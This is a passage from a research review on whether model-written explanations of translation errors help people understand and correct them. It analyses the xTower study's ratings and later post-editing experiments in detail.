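# Explanations of model errors: whether they help users understand an error and correct it

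## What an error explanation contains and how its usefulness is measured

An error explanation is a short text that describes what is wrong with a specific part of a model's output and why. A second model usually writes it to help the person who has to correct the output. Other systems help by only highlighting the wrong words or suggesting replacements, and some do all three. Much of the research concerns machine translation, where translators are routinely paid to correct machine drafts.

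A person can understand an error without being better able to correct it. *xTower* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model that explains and corrects translation errors. Translators gave its explanations two separate scores: an understanding rating, for how far an explanation helps in understanding the nature of the error, and a guidance rating, for how far it guides the reader towards a better translation. Neither rating measures how many errors people correct, so whether either one predicts more corrections has to be tested separately.

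### Post-editing, error spans and quality estimation

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation by hand instead of translating from scratch. In its post-editing standard, ISO (2017) notes that a post-editor deals with three texts: the source, the machine's output and the final version. The standard also separates full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only at a comprehensible text. In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, Lesznyák (2026) argues that this distinction is no longer valid because current systems already produce more or less comprehensible, fluent text. If she is right, editors will find many of the remaining mistakes only by comparing the translation with the source, since a sentence can be good German and still mistranslate the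 English.

An error span is a stretch of words in a translation that a person or a system has marked as wrong. A highlight is a span that an interface shows in colour without giving a reason or a correction. Software represents a span as a pair of numbers. In the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly competition for error-finding systems, competitors must give the position of the span's first character and the position just after its last (WMT, 2026).

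Some errors fit this format poorly. If the translation leaves something out, there are no words to mark, so the competition has a separate field for omissions. A single error can also take up two spans. In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with "eingeben", the German verb for entering data. The right verb takes the auxiliary "bin" instead of "habe", so the annotator marked both the verb and the auxiliary.

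Each span normally carries a severity label. In the competition, a minor error is an imperfection or a matter of style that leaves the core message intact, while a major error confuses or misrepresents the meaning. The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework has a longer scale, from neutral to critical. Its W3C glossary, *MQM Terminology*, defines severity by how the error affects the usability of the text. The glossary also reserves the word "issue" for a potential error that no human evaluator has yet examined. By this definition, most of what an automatic system highlights is an issue, and some of these issues will turn out not to be errors.

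Quality estimation means automatically predicting how good a translation is, or which of its words are wrong, without a correct translation to compare it with. This matters in practice because an editor who had a correct translation would not need to edit the faulty one. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an Italian sentence, "Non parliamo italiano", mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!". One system might give the whole translation a score of 25%, and another might mark the wrong words. A third might use such quality information to rewrite the sentence as "We don't speak Italian." Correcting one model's translation with another model in this way is called automatic post-editing.

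### Five kinds of information about an error

Education researchers have long sorted feedback by how much it reveals. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) orders the types loosely from least to most complex. It also separates verification, a judgment of whether an answer is right, from elaboration, cues that guide the student to the right answer. Five levels are enough to sort explanations of errors in a model's output.

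The least a user can get is a verdict that something is wrong. The task in a new competition in WMT (2026) is to give only this verdict, a yes or no on whether a piece of translation is free of errors. The organisers count a piece as error-free if human annotators marked no error span in it and scored it at least 85 out of 100. The next level of detail is the error's location, called the error span, often given with its severity. An explanation then says what is wrong and why. A hint describes what kind of change to make, without the wording. The most a user can get is a suggested correction, which gives the exact words to replace the error span.

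Explanations and corrections often appear in the same paragraph, and people easily confuse them. A text contains a correction if the reader can copy the replacement from it instead of having to find it themselves, even if the text also contains an explanation. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between hints and direct corrections in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*.

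An example from the xTower paper shows the difference. The English source is "All were wearing avalanche beacons." The German translation, "Alle trugen Lawinenschilder", means that everyone was wearing avalanche signs. Treviso and colleagues use this example to show their model's input and output format; it is not among the outputs that translators rated. Their example has no hint, so the hint in the table is invented.

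| Information | In the avalanche example | What the editor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The translation is "weak", the lowest of five grades | Find the error, work out what it is, find the right German word |
| Location | "Lawinenschilder" is an error span with the severity "major" | Work out what is wrong with the word, find the right one |
| Explanation | The word means "avalanche signs"; beacons are devices for locating people under the snow; the mistake changes the meaning | Find the German word for the device |
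| Hint (invented) | "Use the German name of the rescue device" | Find the German word for the device |
| Suggested correction | "Lawinensuchgeräte" | Check the word and accept it |

In the competition's notation, the location would be the pair 12 and 27, counting characters from zero. A highlight conveys only this pair and the severity, so an editor who has never heard of avalanche beacons might take a while to see what is wrong with the highlighted word.

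The explanation is good by most standards, since it is in English, names the confusion and describes what a beacon is for. But the correct German word, "Lawinensuchgeräte", appears only in the corrected sentence that follows. A translator who already knows the word will produce it at once, and might have done so from the highlight alone. Anyone else now understands the error completely but still has to look the word up, although a resourceful reader could perhaps assemble it from the description, because the compound is built from the German words for avalanche, search and device.

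The hint adds almost nothing here, since anyone who learns that the German word means "signs" will conclude that the current translation must be replaced. A vague hint, such as "check the noun", would give away less than this explanation does. The order of the five can therefore vary in the middle, but the suggested correction keeps its position because only it saves the editor from searching for a word.

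How much an explanation reveals about the correction depends on the error. For example, it is hard to explain that a translation has turned 52 patients into 25 without also correcting the error. An explanation that quotes the source has to mention 52, and the editor can copy the number because the digits are the same in both languages. Similarly, once an explanation identifies a word as superfluous, the editor knows which word to delete. Wrong terms are different, because an explanation can describe the intended meaning at length in the source language without giving the term needed in the target language.

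Some texts called explanations fail the test even for terms. In another example from Treviso and colleagues, a German headline keeps the English words "Indian Govt", and the model's explanation includes the proper German, "Indische Regierung". By the test, that text is an explanation that also contains a correction. If only some of the explanations in an experiment give the replacement, an average over all of them mixes the effects of two kinds of help.

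### Three measures of usefulness

The figure that developers of quality estimation systems usually report is accuracy, meaning agreement with human annotators. For error spans, Lavie and colleagues count characters. Precision (P) is the share of the characters marked by the system that the annotator marked too, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's characters that the system found. The two combine into a single score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a system marks "trugen Lawinenschilder" where the annotator marked only the noun, 15 of its 22 characters are right. P is then 0.68, R is 1 and F1 is 0.81. (A correct position with the wrong severity earns half credit.)

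That calculation doesn't involve any editors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) object that such evaluations assume marking errors will help editors once it is accurate enough. That assumption may be wrong, because a translator who would have noticed the avalanche signs anyway gains at most a little time from a perfect highlight. To find out whether help is useful, researchers have to study people, and they look at what users say, what they do and what results.

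Ratings and questionnaires record what users say about an explanation. Ratings are easy to collect for every explanation, so researchers can use them to compare clear explanations with muddled ones. They are also the only one of the three measures that assesses understanding, though a quiz on the error would assess it better. But a rating records only an impression. Raters who score an explanation for guidance judge how much it would help in writing a better translation, without having to write one. The score also depends on what they already know. A translator who already has the word "Lawinensuchgerät" in mind may find the avalanche explanation excellent guidance, while a colleague without it finds the same text incomplete. A fluent but false explanation can get a high score from a reader who can't check it. Nobody knows in advance how many more errors users will correct when an explanation's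 rating is one point higher.

Editing software can log what users do. Sarti and colleagues built an editing interface that logs each keystroke, the times at which a translator enters and leaves a segment (usually a sentence), and the removal of highlights. Researchers use such logs to compute editing time, the number of keystrokes and the length of pauses, which they treat as signs of effort. Productivity is the amount of source text processed per unit of time. Sarti and colleagues exclude pauses of more than five minutes, assuming that the translator has taken a break. Where a system suggests corrections, researchers can also use the log to count how many the user accepts.

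These records are firmer evidence than impressions, but they are still ambiguous. Fast editing may mean that the help worked or that the editor stopped reading carefully. A long pause at a highlight may be productive thought or confusion. Accepting every suggestion works well if all of them are right, but if some are wrong it is over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Leaving a highlighted word unchanged may be negligence or the correct response to a false alarm. The log alone can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't record whether the final wording is right.

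To measure whether a correction improved the text, someone has to judge the edited version. One way is to have annotators mark the errors in both the machine's version and the edited one, then compare the two. In the protocol of Kocmi and colleagues, annotators first mark every error span and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. A common alternative computes the score from the spans, subtracting 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so the avalanche sentence would rise from −5 to 0 after correction. Kocmi and colleagues criticise this formula because it ignores length. For example, a text with two major errors scores −10, but the same text repeated twice scores −20. They also note that annotators generally agree poorly under the established protocols, so a small difference in quality between two edited versions may be noise.

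Planting errors gives a cleaner count of how many an editor fixes, because the experimenter knows where each error is and what the right text was. Before the editing starts, experimenters often insert a few critical errors by hand, which are errors that seriously change the meaning, such as a lost negation. Sarti and colleagues negated statements, reversed adjectives, inverted numbers and corrupted acronyms. But planted errors are somewhat artificial. An inverted number is not much like the word-choice mistakes that fluent systems make, and, as with the 52 patients, explaining it may be nearly the same as correcting it.

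The quality of the final translation doesn't show what the editor understood, because an editor who copies "Lawinensuchgeräte" without thinking produces the same sentence as one who understands the error. Measuring what the help contributed also requires a comparison group. If editors with explanations fix eight of ten planted errors, and similar editors working on the same texts without help also fix eight, the explanations didn't increase the number of errors fixed, even if people rated them highly. The comparison must also match the claim. When an interface shows an explanation together with a suggested correction and the translations improve, the correction alone may account for the improvement. Only a comparison with a group that sees the correction without the explanation can rule that out.

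## Translators rate explanations on two questions: the xTower study

Before xTower, systems that looked for errors in machine translations mostly returned scores or highlights without explanations. How Treviso and colleagues trained xTower matters for the translators' ratings because the training data shaped what its explanations include and omit.

### Training a model to explain errors

xTower is a version of TowerBase, a language model with 13 billion parameters that its developers made by training Meta's Llama 2 further for multilingual work. A sister model, TowerInstruct, could already translate and correct translations, but it couldn't take a translation with marked errors and explain them one by one.

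Training a model to do this takes many explained errors. Treviso and colleagues started with translations from the Conference on Machine Translation's 2022 competition, in which human annotators had already marked the error spans and graded their severity under the MQM framework. The data contained 33,442 translations with 63,188 error spans, from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the explanations. For each translation, it received the source, the translation with its error spans tagged, and a one-word grade for overall quality. In half of the cases, it also received a reference translation (a correct translation of the same source). It had to write one explanation per error span, followed by a corrected translation on a new line.

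Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output, as was done here, is called distillation. The team combined GPT-4's texts with ordinary translation data and trained one model for all the languages. People had marked the errors, but GPT-4 wrote all the explanations, and the team inspected only a few of its outputs. xTower therefore reproduces GPT-4's way of explaining errors, including any flaws.

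The output format may have affected the guidance ratings. xTower always gives a corrected translation after its explanations, so an explanation doesn't need to contain the replacement wording. The avalanche explanation, for example, leaves it out. Treviso and colleagues chose this order to help xTower's own corrections, by having the model work through the errors first. But an editor who reads only the explanations may not see the replacement wording. The raters probably didn't see the corrected translation either, since their instructions for the relatedness task mention the highlighted errors and the explanations but not the corrected sentence.

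xTower doesn't find errors. Either human annotators mark the error spans or another program does, in this case XCOMET, a model that predicts which words of a translation are wrong. For the evaluation, the team used translations from the 2023 competition. Human annotators had marked 69,564 error spans in them, and XCOMET marked 108,507. For English to German it marked nearly twice as many as the humans. Some of the extra spans may be errors that the annotators missed, but Treviso and colleagues treat the surplus as a tendency to predict too many. xTower received no reference translations for this test, which is how it would have to work in practice.

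### Whether the explanation matches the error

An explanation can only help with an error if it is about that error, so the team first had annotators rate how closely each explanation related to its error. They hired six annotators through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, three for English to German and three for Chinese to English. The paper's abstract describes them as expert translators, and its appendix describes them as native speakers of German or Chinese who were fluent in English and earned $24 an hour.

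For each language pair, the annotators read explanations for 50 translations with error spans marked by humans and 50 with spans marked by XCOMET, for a total of 561 explanations. They rated how accurately each explanation described the highlighted error, using a continuous slider from 0 to 6. A score of 0 meant the explanation was unrelated to the error, 2 meant it was somewhat faithful, 4 mostly faithful and 6 completely faithful. The labels also included grammar, so an accurate explanation could lose points for clumsy prose.

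With human-marked spans, the mean relatedness was 4.4 for English to German and 4.3 for Chinese to English. With XCOMET's spans, it was 3.5 and 3.4. The same model wrote all of these explanations, so the drop of about 0.9 points most likely comes from the spans. When XCOMET marks a correct phrase as an error, xTower has to explain an error that doesn't exist. Scores also fell slightly as the number of spans in a translation rose, but only with XCOMET's spans.

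The annotators often disagreed with one another. To measure this, the team repeatedly compared one randomly chosen annotator's score with the average of the other two, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the explanations identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With human-marked spans, the correlation was 0.51 for English to German but only 0.20 for Chinese to English, so one annotator's score told you little about the others'. Treviso and colleagues describe the overall agreement as fair to moderate and typical for ratings of explanations. That is reasonable for the average, but the helpfulness study used only human-marked spans, where Chinese-to-English agreement was lowest.

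### Four kinds of explanation

The team also sorted the explanations by whether the error span was correct and whether the explanation was good. The cutoff for a good explanation was a mean relatedness rating of 4.

| Category | Share | Mean relatedness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct span, accurate explanation | 31.3% | 5.3 | "Indian Govt" stands untranslated in a German headline; the explanation includes "Indische Regierung" |
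| Correct span, inaccurate explanation | 14.1% | 1.6 | "Schlagwort" stands for "catchphrase"; the explanation is about the quotation marks around it |
| Incorrect span, valuable explanation | 27.8% | 5.3 | "Schuld zu quälen" is part of a phrase about agonising over guilt; according to the explanation, it is idiomatic German |
| Incorrect span, worthless explanation | 26.8% | 1.3 | The explanation is about the hyphen in "Balenciaga-Chef", which it treats as correct but perhaps awkward |

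Treviso and colleagues combine the accurate and the valuable explanations, which together make up 59.1% of the total. They warn that more than a quarter of all explanations misidentify the error or offer boilerplate. That warning is too mild, because their figure of 26.8% covers only the incorrect spans. A wrong explanation of a real error is no more useful to an editor, and including those raises the share of poor explanations to about 41%.

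More than half of the spans in this analysis were marked incorrectly. In about half of those cases, xTower still wrote something valuable, usually that the marked words were fine. Such an explanation can help an editor leave correct text alone, but it contradicts the highlight, so the editor has to decide which to believe. A small addition can also make it less useful. In the hyphen example, xTower wrote that the marked text was not incorrect, but then added an unnecessary stylistic objection.

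The paper's example of an accurate explanation concerns a German translation of the headline "Indian govt withdraws appeal to hug cows on Valentine's Day after criticism". xTower's explanation is that the words "Indian Govt" are a "direct transliteration" that breaks the rules of German grammar. But the translation system left an English abbreviation untranslated, which has little to do with transliteration or grammar. The replacement, "Indische Regierung", is nevertheless right, so an editor could paste it in without learning what the error was.

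The same headline has a more serious problem. It translates "appeal" as "Berufung", an appeal to a higher court, while the reference uses "Aufruf", a call to the public. The explanation printed in the paper covers only the first two words, so an editor who relied on it alone would still publish a headline saying that the government is dropping a court case about cows.

This example's guidance is excellent, because it includes the answer to copy, but its account of the error is mediocre. The average ratings show the opposite pattern, and most of xTower's explanations seem to describe the error better than they guide its correction.

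### Understanding and guidance

The team brought back four of the six annotators to rate helpfulness. The understanding question was "How helpful is the explanation in improving the understanding of the nature of the ...", and the guidance question was "How helpful is the explanation in guiding towards writing a better translation?" The annotators answered on what Treviso and colleagues call a six-point scale, from less to more helpful. The paper's text defines only scores above 4 on understanding, which mean that the explanation clearly identifies the error and adds relevant details about it.

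The team used only error spans marked by humans and dropped every sample with an overall relatedness below 4, so the 182 explanations the annotators saw were not a random selection of xTower's output. The team wanted to know how much an explanation helps when its information is accurate, and a poor explanation of a false alarm wouldn't help on either question.

| | English to German | Chinese to English |
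|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 83 | 99 |
| Understanding rating, mean ± standard deviation | 4.6 ± 1.7 | 4.4 ± 2.1 |
| Guidance rating, mean ± standard deviation | 3.9 ± 1.6 | 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Difference between the means | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Rank correlation between the two ratings | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Treviso and colleagues conclude that the explanations hint at a correction but could be more specific. They quote one annotator who found many explanations very clear about the nature of the error but less useful for writing a correction, "as they do not suggest a correction." The annotator added that they still point the editor in the right direction. This comment is the only direct evidence of why a rater scored guidance lower, and it is consistent with the format of the training data. But it comes from one person, and it can't be true of every explanation, since the "Indian Govt" text does suggest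 a correction.

The paper doesn't give the number of explanations, out of 182, that contained the replacement wording, which would be useful to know. Suppose the raters gave equal scores on both questions whenever an explanation contained it. If half of the English-to-German explanations did, the average difference in the other half would have to be 1.4 to produce the overall difference of 0.7. If none did, 0.7 would be the average difference for an explanation without a fix. Anyone with the original ratings could check this quickly by separating the explanations that contain the wording from those that don't.

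For Chinese to English, the understanding ratings had a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Since ratings can't go above 6, a spread this wide is possible only if some ratings were below 2, even though all of these explanations had passed the relatedness filter. Either some explanations described the error faithfully but didn't help the rater understand it, perhaps because the error was obvious, or some bad explanations passed the filter. The second possibility is quite likely, because agreement on relatedness was only 0.20.

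### How a high correlation and a gap fit together

The correlation of 0.85 between the two questions is compatible with the lower score for guidance. A correlation measures whether explanations rated higher on one question also tend to be rated higher on the other, regardless of the overall level of the scores. If every rater had given each explanation exactly 0.7 points less for guidance than for understanding, the correlation would have been a perfect 1.

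Five invented explanations show this with less tidy numbers.

| Invented explanation | Understanding | Guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| E | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 4.56 | 3.86 | 0.70 |

The order is the same on both questions except that C and D swap places. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an explanation's two ranks and n is the number of explanations. C and D each differ by one rank, so Σd² is 2, and with n = 5 the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The means still differ by 0.7, as they did for English to German.

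A developer could therefore judge fairly well which of two xTower explanations gives better guidance by asking only about understanding. But understanding scores are systematically higher than guidance scores, so the developer couldn't use them to judge whether the guidance is good enough. Comparisons could also go wrong for explanation D, which ranks second of the five on understanding but third on guidance.

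Some of the correlation may also come from the raters. Each rater answered two similarly worded questions about the same short text, and one answer tends to influence the other in that situation. A generous rater also gives higher scores on both questions. But the filter probably lowered the correlation, because it removed nonsensical explanations that would have scored badly on both. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

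### Whether the gap is larger than noise

Treviso and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the understanding and guidance ratings. The rough test that follows is this report's own calculation from their figures.

Each explanation received both ratings, so the quantity of interest is the difference between them within each explanation. Its variance depends on how closely the two ratings move together:

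variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the understanding and guidance ratings, and r is the correlation between them. For English to German this gives 1.7² + 1.6² − 2 × 0.85 × 1.7 × 1.6 = 0.83, and the square root is 0.91. Dividing 0.91 by the square root of the number of explanations, 83, gives a standard error of 0.10. This is about how much the average difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the exercise with other explanations of the same kind.

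| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

By convention, researchers take a difference seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. This gap is seven, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which explanations the raters saw.

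The calculation makes some assumptions that are not quite true, such as that Spearman's rank correlation equals the Pearson correlation the formula requires. This matters little, because even if the correlation were zero, which would make the noise much larger, the gap would still be 2.7 standard errors for English to German and 3.7 for Chinese to English.

The assumption that the ratings are independent is more doubtful, because several explanations can belong to the same translation and each rater scored many explanations. Related ratings carry less information than the same number of independent ones. But for the gap to shrink to two standard errors, the 83 English-to-German ratings would have to carry no more information than about 7 independent ones, and the 99 Chinese-to-English ratings no more than about 8. The calculation also assumes that each explanation counts once and that the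 published spread is the spread of those ratings.

However, there were only four raters, and having them rate more explanations wouldn't show whether other translators agree. Perhaps these four are unusually demanding about guidance, and another four would have given both questions the same score. The standard errors above don't account for this possibility, because they estimate how the results would vary if the same people rated other explanations. The gap appears in both language pairs, which had different annotators. That is somewhat reassuring, but two small groups are still weak evidence for a claim about translators in general.

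The same caution applies to comparing the languages. Guidance was rated 0.6 points lower for Chinese to English than for English to German, while understanding was only 0.2 points lower. One possible reason is that the native German speakers were judging help with writing their own language, while the native Chinese speakers were judging help with writing English. An explanation that leaves the wording open may be less helpful to someone writing in a second language. But the texts, raters and errors all differed between the two groups, and the difference in guidance is only about two standard errors, even on the generous assumption that the ratings are independent.

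### What could have widened or narrowed the gap

A real gap between the two scores shows a gap between understanding and guidance only if a 4 on one question means about as much as a 4 on the other. The label for understanding requires an explanation to identify the error clearly and give relevant details, which a decent explanation does almost by definition. If the top of the guidance scale required a specific correction, an explanation without one could never reach it, and the scale itself would have created part of the gap. Without comparable labels, the size of the gap in points doesn't mean much, and it is safer to say only that raters saw some difference.

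The filter may also have widened the gap between the understanding and guidance ratings. Raters judged relatedness, or how accurately an explanation described the error, and later how far it helped them understand the error. Because these questions are similar, keeping only explanations with high relatedness should raise understanding more than guidance. The discarded explanations would also have shown little gap, since a nonsensical text scores near zero on both questions. A translator using xTower with XCOMET would see unfiltered explanations, for which the gap is probably smaller than 0.7 and 1.1 and both ratings are almost certainly lower.

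The raters may also have been able to see a correct translation. The instructions for the relatedness task told them to score each explanation in the context of the source and the reference, but whether the helpfulness task also showed a reference is unclear from the paper's text. Even if it didn't, some raters may have remembered the right wording, because they had worked on the relatedness task and the samples had already gone through it. An editor at work wouldn't already know the right wording, and knowing it could have raised or lowered the guidance ratings.

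Because the raters never edited anything, their ratings don't show how the 0.7-point gap between understanding and guidance would affect editing. Editors could understand many errors and still fail to fix them, or they could just need a few extra seconds with a dictionary. For professional translators, the short delay seems more plausible in most cases, because finding the right word is a routine part of their work. Treviso and colleagues acknowledge that xTower's explanations may not always guide users effectively.

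### Later studies

A non-exhaustive search found no later study in which people answered both questions. Two papers come close, and in both, people had to correct something with the explanations available to them.

*TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes an editing tool that highlights errors and shows an explanation by GPT-4o when the user moves the cursor over one. Twelve volunteers, between them native speakers of six languages, each worked on eight sentences, two in each of four conditions: a spreadsheet, the tool without suggestions, the tool with XCOMET's highlights, and the tool with GPT-4o's highlights and explanations. Afterwards they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, which covers matters such as mental demand, effort and frustration but has no question about understanding an error or about guidance.

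The results suggest that the explanations added little to the highlights. The average workload, summed over five kinds, was 15.4 without suggestions, 11.6 with XCOMET's highlights and 11.3 with GPT-4o's highlights and explanations. Users rated their own performance almost the same in all three cases. The highlights came from different models and may have differed in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Wasti and colleagues ran pairwise tests only between the spreadsheet and the version with explanations, and the whole interface differed between those two. They also didn't report how many errors the volunteers corrected.

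In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) did count corrections, but of computer programs. They gave 103 people a short Python program with one fault and an error message. Some people saw the standard message. Others saw a language model's rewrite, which either briefly gave the likely cause and a short hint towards the repair or explained the reasoning at more length. People had up to three attempts, and a repair counted only if the program then passed hidden tests. Afterwards, they rated the message for readability, mental load and tone.

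Participants found the brief rewrites clearer and less demanding than the standard messages, but they did not fix significantly more programs with them, or fix them significantly faster or in significantly fewer attempts. This fits the concern raised by the xTower ratings, where people liked the explanations more than they expected to be guided by them. But the experiment was small, with about 35 people per group. If roughly half of them would succeed with the standard message, the rewrites would have had to raise the success rate by about 33 percentage points to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result (again the author's own calculation). The experiment could easily have missed a smaller improvement that would still be well worth having.

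## When a model makes the correction

Someone who reads an explanation and still doesn't fix the error may have lacked information or failed to use it. Researchers can partly separate these cases by giving a language model the same kind of explanation and asking it for the correction. If the model fixes more errors with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains useful information. If the model fixes few additional errors when it is also given the exact replacement wording, the explanation contained nearly everything this particular model needed.

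Such a test has to compare the same model with and without the explanation. Most of the experiments on translation lack that comparison.

### xTower's own corrections

xTower writes a corrected translation after its explanations. Treviso and colleagues scored these corrections for three language pairs: the two whose explanations translators rated, plus Hebrew to English. Their main measure was COMET, a model trained on human quality judgments that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a reference. They report it in points out of 100.

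| COMET score | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| xTower's correction, human-marked spans | 81.3 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3.5's correction, same spans | 80.6 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 translating from scratch | 82.7 | 80.9 | 79.9 |

xTower's gains are 2.9, 0.2 and 1.4 points. The team cites a rule of thumb that a difference of about 1 point agrees with human judgment 90% of the time, so the 0.2-point gain for Hebrew is negligible.

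The team also reported that xTower had fixed 80% of the marked errors for German, 83% for Hebrew and 84% for Chinese. But they measured this by string matching, which only checks whether the marked words are gone. If xTower had replaced "Lawinenschilder" (avalanche signs) with "Lawinenhunde" (avalanche dogs), string matching would have counted the error as fixed. It is safer to say that xTower changed 80 to 84% of the marked spans.

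GPT-3.5 scored higher on COMET when it translated from scratch than when it corrected the faulty translation. xTower did too for English to German, scoring 82.2 from scratch and 81.3 when correcting. The explanations may still be useful, since a corrector has to work with an existing translation, but a gain over the original translation is an easy standard to meet.

Treviso and colleagues' experiment with xTower has no condition in which a model gets the error spans without explanations. The gain could therefore come from the explanations, the spans, or simply a second model making another attempt at the sentence. They write that comprehensive explanations can further improve correction, but their experiment can't show this. To test it, they would have needed a second version of xTower, trained on the same data with the explanations removed.

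Two of their other results are indirectly relevant. Quality improved most where the explanations best matched the errors, but good explanations also tended to accompany poor original translations. A glaring error is easier to explain than a subtle one, and correcting it raises the score more, so good explanations and large gains would occur together even if the explanations contributed nothing.

The other result points the opposite way. Explanations of XCOMET's spans matched their errors much less well than explanations of human-marked spans, yet the corrections were about as good, with gains of 2.9, 1.0 and 1.0 points. If the explanations were doing most of the work, worse explanations should have led to worse corrections. (XCOMET and COMET are related models, so XCOMET may be good at marking exactly the words that COMET penalises.)

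In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) tested how much error spans help a model correct a translation when it isn't told why the marked words are wrong. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models different amounts of information about a faulty translation. One prompt only asked for an improvement, another added a quality score, and a third gave the location, type and severity of the error, for example "a major mistranslation error" at certain words.

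Without further training, the model did about equally well with all three. The version trained to use the error annotations scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher on COMET than the version trained only on the general request. COMET runs from 0 to 1 here, so that is 4 to 6 points on the scale of the table above. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the texts and the version of COMET differed. But xTower was also trained on marked errors, and the marked spans alone could plausibly account for its whole gain.

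### Explanations passed to a second model

Sharma (2025), in *Leveraging QE-based Explanations for Quality-Informed Corrections*, used xTower to explain translation errors and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct them. Gemini received the source, the translation and xTower's explanation, with an instruction to correct the translation accordingly. Sharma entered this system in the correction task of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation. The task covered 6,000 translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian.

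Sharma describes the results as strong and consistent improvements, but his table gives scores only for the corrected translations, with COMET between 0.66 and 0.78. Without scores for the originals, readers can't tell from the table whether the translations improved. The organisers computed the change, and Lavie and colleagues report it with the other systems' results. BLEURT, in the last column, is also a trained measure, and it compares a translation with a reference.

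| System | Information about the errors | Average change in COMET | Average change in BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmanabhan, best of several translations | None | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| Organisers' retranslation | None | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Organisers' correction | XCOMET's quality estimates | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Sharma | xTower's explanations | −0.006 | −0.024 |
| Padmanabhan, filling in blanks | Error spans | −0.011 | −0.011 |

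On average, Sharma's system made the translations slightly worse. Only the Icelandic translations improved, by 0.019, and the originals were weak enough that several other systems improved them too. The organisers' correction system, which used quality estimates without xTower's explanations, did better than Sharma's. But it used a different model, Google's Gemma 3, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

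The winning system used no explanations. Padmanabhan (2025), in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*, had up to six models translate each text again and kept the highest-scoring version, which could be the original. The result makes the method look better than it is, because he chose the versions with the same COMET model that the organisers used for the ranking, so the score could hardly go down. The gain on BLEURT was half as large.

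His other system is closer to a test of spans without explanations. It replaced the marked words with blanks, told a model which words had been wrong, and had it fill in the blanks. The translations got worse in all six languages. Some of the damage came from clumsy mistakes, such as an English placeholder left in the middle of a Japanese sentence, and Padmanabhan blames his prompts for part of the damage. The two negative numbers don't show that explanations are better than spans, because the correcting models were so different.

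Correction failed so often here because most of the originals came from language models and were already good, so changes could harm them more than improve them. The error annotations were also automatic, and in the competition's separate task of finding error spans, the best system reached an average F1 of only 13%, while a second human annotator reached 47% against the first. When a span is a false alarm, explaining it can lead a capable model to change a correct phrase.

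*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports much larger gains with newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated e-commerce texts from English into six languages, and Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors. A third model then corrected only the listed errors. For each error, the list gave the marked words, the error type, the severity, a short explanation and a suggested replacement. No version of the experiment tested the explanations and replacements separately.

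Wang and Wu did vary the instructions to the evaluator, the model that lists the errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all the corrections.

| Instructions to the evaluator | COMET gain, German | COMET gain, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A standard prompt for marking errors | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| The same, with definitions of error types and a rule to supply exact replacements | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| The same, with similar sentences from the company's past translations | 3.54 | 3.04 |

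For German, almost all of the gain came with the past translations. The corrector received these only through the evaluator's list, presumably as better replacements, such as the term the company always uses for a product feature. A model can't work out from general ability alone which of two correct terms a company prefers, so even an excellent corrector would have to guess if the explanation were only that the term is inconsistent with house style.

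The gains are probably smaller than they look. The reference translations come from the same collection as the retrieved examples, so a corrector that adopts the company's phrasing moves closer to the reference and scores higher, whether or not the old phrasing was wrong. A version of COMET that uses no reference rose by 1.84 points for German and 1.59 for Chinese, but fell by 1.65 for Italian and 0.99 for Japanese. When Wang and Wu had a second model check and edit the corrected German translations, the score fell with five of the seven models, stayed the same with one and rose slightly with one.

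### Stating the fix, the problem or only that something is wrong

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering the question. In this experiment, which isn't about translation, the same models correct the same kinds of error with different amounts of help.

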